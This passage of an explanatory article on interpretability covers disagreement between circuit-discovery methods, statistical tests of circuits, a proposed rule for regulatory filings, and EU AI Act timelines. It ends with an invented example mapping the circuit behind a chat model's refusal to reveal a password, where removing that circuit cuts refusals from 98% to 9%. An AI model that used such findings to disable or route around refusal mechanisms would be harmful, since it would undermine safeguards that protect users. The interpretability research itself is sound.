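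At the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues measured on 200 IOI examples, rerunning a method 100 times would take about 35 minutes for EAP, three days for Edge Pruning and three weeks for ACDC. Ten ACDC reruns would take about two days and still give 45 pairs of circuits to compare.

Analysts also need to calculate the uncertainty correctly. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored GPT-2 small's edges on ten samples of IOI prompts and found that 9.1% of edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. To filter out unstable edges, they gave each edge a confidence interval of μ ± 1.96σ/√10, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores over ten bootstrap samples.

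That interval is too narrow, because σ is already an estimate of the standard error. Suppose μ and σ are both 0.020. The formula gives an interval of 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge looks reliably helpful. The usual bootstrap interval, μ ± 1.96σ, runs from −0.019 to 0.059, which includes zero, so even the sign is uncertain. The narrower interval would also keep shrinking as the analyst added bootstrap runs, even with no new prompts.

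Méloux and colleagues also recommend varying the settings and disclosing when a mechanism appears under only some of them. For example, they suggest trying several noise amplitudes when corrupting prompts with random noise. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. An analyst who tried only one amplitude could easily miss this.

Researchers should check how the settings affect the written claim as well as the circuit. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and prompt corruption explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. The metric explained only 0.7%, but it had the largest effect on the written claim. An analyst who looked only at the circuits would have standardized the ablation and left most of the disagreement between claims unresolved.

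### Scores instead of a list of edges

A list of the edges in a circuit doesn't show which edges scored just above or below the cutoff. If a paper reports every edge's score, readers can see these near ties and rebuild the circuit at any size. The BlackboxNLP 2025 competition accepted both formats. Teams that submitted lists had to provide nine circuits for each model and task, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model, but a single file of scores was enough to build all nine (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

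Readers can also use scores to build circuits for different purposes. The competition used two measures, both based on faithfulness across the nine sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits perform the task more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better. Nikankin and colleagues explain that the standard code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute value for CMD, so the same scores produce two different circuits.

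Scores from different families of methods are harder to compare. Edge Pruning's switches run from 0 to 1, so they don't show whether an edge helps or hurts. In a second paper with the main title *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to recover the signs from EAP-IG scores or gradients before they could combine the methods.

The scores also measure importance imperfectly. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual greedy search with an integer program, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The totals rose substantially, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Analysts could therefore directly patch the edges closest to the cutoff and publish those results alongside the scores.

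### Consensus circuits

When methods disagree, an analyst can combine their results. Mondorf and colleagues tried taking the mean, the maximum and the minimum of each edge's scores, and the mean worked best. If the scores only record whether an edge is in the circuit, the maximum gives the union of the circuits and the minimum gives their intersection.

Their strongest entry averaged three variants of EAP with a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. Across three model-task pairs, its average CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG alone. Average CMD was 0.03 for both. Combining the methods therefore made the circuits better at the task but brought them no closer to the model's behavior. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a higher CPR does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

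A consensus circuit can be less faithful than the circuits it came from. Keeping only stable edges raised CPR in all six of Nikankin and colleagues' validation comparisons but made CMD worse in four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. This may be because the filter removes edges that partly cancel each other out in the full model.

Redundancy causes a similar problem. If components a and b form an OR gate, one method may find the circuit {a} and another {b}, and the intersection of the two is empty. An analyst should therefore treat a consensus circuit as a new candidate, test its faithfulness from scratch, and publish it with the original circuits.

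### Statistical tests of a single circuit

A faithfulness score of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed five tests that provide this kind of comparison. Three compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the prompts. The researchers allowed a margin of 10 percentage points.
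- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path. The random path shows how much an irrelevant edge typically changes the score.

The other two tests are easier to pass. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. It passes the partial necessity test if removing it usually does more damage than removing a random circuit.

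Shi and colleagues applied the ideal tests to six known circuits, two of them in compiled Tracr models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Comparing years | fail | fail | fail |

About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the year-comparison circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. But both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

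The independence test is the most relevant to disagreement between methods. In the toy model with two identical sub-circuits, C₁ fails this test because C₂ remains, so a failure is a reason to look for a second circuit. C₁ and C₂ could each pass the other ideal tests without anyone learning that there are two circuits.

A circuit can also pass because the test used too few prompts. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 65% of prompts, and the equivalence test allows up to 60%. With 20 prompts, we would expect 13 wins, just one above the limit of 12, so the circuit would usually pass. With 1,000 prompts, we would expect 650 wins against a limit of 600, so it would usually fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit passes their equivalence and independence tests. The equivalence test also doesn't measure the size of each difference, so a circuit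 that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest would pass.

The results of removal tests also depend on the ablation method. When Shi and colleagues ablated with signals from corrupted prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that removal tests alone are not enough to judge a circuit.

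### Specification curves

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they realized that researchers could often get a striking result by trying several reasonable analyses and publishing only one. One response is to run every defensible analysis and report all the results. Mahale adapted this approach from work by Steegen and colleagues on "multiverse analysis" and by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson on specification curves.

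A specification curve is a chart whose upper part shows the result of every specification, sorted in order. The lower part marks which options each specification used. If the marks for one metric cluster under one result, the metric probably influences that result. An even spread of marks along the chart suggests that an option makes little difference. In Mahale's chart, the marks for random seeds had no visible pattern.

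Several specifications can share one discovery run, which reduces the compute the calculation needs. Mahale's 15,840 specifications came from 1,320 runs, because the analysis applied four metrics and three size thresholds to each set of edge scores. The same number of runs would take far longer with ACDC or Edge Pruning than with attribution methods.

The specifications in a curve are not independent experiments, so doubling the number of similar options doubles the number of results without doubling the evidence. Mahale therefore did not calculate p-values across specifications.

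### Mahale's filing rule

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim from a circuit is stable enough for a company to file with a regulator:

1. List the choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish fixed computer code that turns any circuit into a statement. A language model should not do this, because its own variability would add to the disagreement.
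3. Run all the specifications. Calculate the share that produce the most common statement, and the flip rate, which is how often two specifications produce different statements.
4. Choose a tolerance α, and accept the statement only if its share is at least 1 − α.
5. Publish the share, the flip rate, the proportion of specifications discarded under each option, and a breakdown of any combined figures.

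In Mahale's own study, the most common statement had a share of 41.1%. The planned tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 required shares of 95%, 90% and 80%, so the statement failed at all three and would pass only with a tolerance of about 0.59. The simplest kind of statement, written for people affected by a decision, had only two versions, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%, which was still too low.

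The 41.1% figure also excludes the specifications that produced no acceptable circuit. Counting them as failures to support the statement would lower the figure to 19.6%. There are reasons to exclude failed searches, but a company should publish both figures.

Specifications can still disagree considerably when a statement passes. If 80% of them produce the same statement, two chosen at random would produce different statements 32–36% of the time. At 95%, this falls to about 10%, so the strictest tolerance seems most suitable for claims that people will rely on.

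### Whether the EU AI Act requires circuits

Mahale designed the statements with the EU AI Act in mind, but the Act does not require evidence about circuits. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the technical documentation from providers of high-risk AI systems must cover, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, the system's capabilities and limitations, and the procedures used to test it. Providers must also assess the technical measures that help deployers, the organizations using the system, interpret its outputs.

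None of this mentions circuits, attention heads or other internal parts of a neural network. The closest wording requires an explanation of how "software components build on or feed into each other", which most naturally refers to the parts of a software system. A provider could probably describe its system's general logic without circuit discovery, but one that includes a circuit still needs to describe it accurately.

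These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" (European Commission, *Article 86*) from a deployer that uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it must also enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Someone refused a loan would learn more from the facts that counted against them than from a list of attention heads.

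The right's start date was 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page notes, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before then.

### When published explanations conflict

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same behavior. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed competing explanations of how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining elements such as rotations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) later brought both explanations into one framework. Lan and colleagues report that each explanation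 was partly correct, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

A good first step is for each team to test both circuits under both teams' settings. If each circuit works only under its own team's ablation method, the ablation method is the likely source of the conflict. If both circuits work under both methods, the teams could move on to interchange tests. Each team can run these tests only if the other has published its prompts, code and settings.

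Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results after a paper appears. In their example, a researcher reported in a forum comment that a stricter test of the IOI explanation recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. Someone reading only the paper would not know about this result. They also propose tools that would trace each claim to its supporting evidence and alert readers if that evidence turned out to be wrong.

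The platform is only a proposal, and it would depend on researchers volunteering their time. Lan and colleagues also warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, so they want guidelines to set minimum requirements rather than serve as proof that a study is correct.

### Deciding which analyses count

The filing rule depends heavily on the list of specifications, and a company could choose a list that guarantees agreement. In Mahale's study, a company that allowed only circuits with 5,000 or more edges would get a share of 100%, but random circuits of that size would also give 100%.

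Adding near-duplicate methods also changes the share of methods that support a statement. If five variants of one method support it and one different method contradicts it, the share is 83%. Giving each family of methods equal weight reduces it to 50%. Analysts should choose the list of methods before seeing results, then publish the share for each family and circuit size, along with the share for random circuits.

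The measured flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound for the full range of defensible choices, although Mahale argues that leaving out optimal ablation makes it one. The missing specifications might mostly support the most common statement. For example, if 41 of 100 specifications support that statement and the analyst adds 60 more that all support it, the share rises from 41% to 63%.

Unreliable methods should not have as much influence as reliable ones. Mondorf and colleagues left one method out of their final combinations because its results were clearly worse, but Mahale's discards were uneven and left one metric with more than half the remaining votes. The fairest approach is to require every circuit to pass the same faithfulness test on new prompts. That test may still favor methods designed for the type of ablation it uses, so the report should show results before and after the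 exclusions.

Methods can also agree because they share the same flaw. Three of the four methods in Mondorf and colleagues' best combination were variants of EAP, so they may all score the same edges wrongly. Agreement between ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning would be better evidence. The analyst could also patch a random sample of the edges that every method excluded. If none of 200 such edges had a large effect, the analyst could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the excluded edges have one. This test could miss redundant edges, which the analyst would have to ablate in groups.

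### A model report

A short report on an invented example might contain the following. A small chat model, with the same 32,491-edge graph as GPT-2 small, refuses to repeat a password from its instructions. The corrupted prompts ask for a username instead. The metric is the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

The analyst runs EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge Pruning, each with two ablations and five prompt samples. This gives 30 circuits of about 400 edges each. The analyst decides in advance to keep those whose faithfulness on new prompts is between 0.85 and 1.15.

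| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits kept | 24 of 30: six from EAP-IG, nine from ACDC, nine from Edge Pruning |
| Faithfulness | 0.86 to 1.08, with a median of 0.93 |
| Average overlap, same method | 0.60 |
| Average overlap, different methods | 0.25, compared with 0.006 by chance |
| Core: edges in all 24 circuits | 45 edges, with a faithfulness of 0.31 on their own |
| Union: edges in at least one circuit | 2,100 edges, with a faithfulness of 1.04 |
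| Transfer to requests phrased as orders | Average faithfulness of 0.88 |
| Transfer to requests hidden in a story | Average faithfulness of 0.41 |
| Refusals after removing the core | 93%, down from 98% |
| Refusals after removing the union | 9%, compared with 90% after removing 2,100 random edges |
| Circuits with most edges entering layers 7–9 | 22 of the 24 kept (92%), 25 of all 30 (83%), none of 1,000 random circuits |

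These results support three claims:

- About 400 edges are enough to produce the refusal when the request is a direct question or an order.
- Most edges in a typical circuit enter layers 7–9. This passes the filing rule at α = 0.10 for the 24 circuits kept, but not at α = 0.05. With all 30 circuits, it passes only at α = 0.20.
- Removing the 2,100 edges in the union prevents most refusals of direct requests.

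They do not support three others:

- The model needs the 45 core edges to refuse. It still refuses 93% of the time without them.
- The circuits explain refusals in general. They transfer poorly to requests hidden in a story.
- The three methods found the same mechanism. An overlap of 0.25 leaves this open, and the analyst has not yet run an interchange test.
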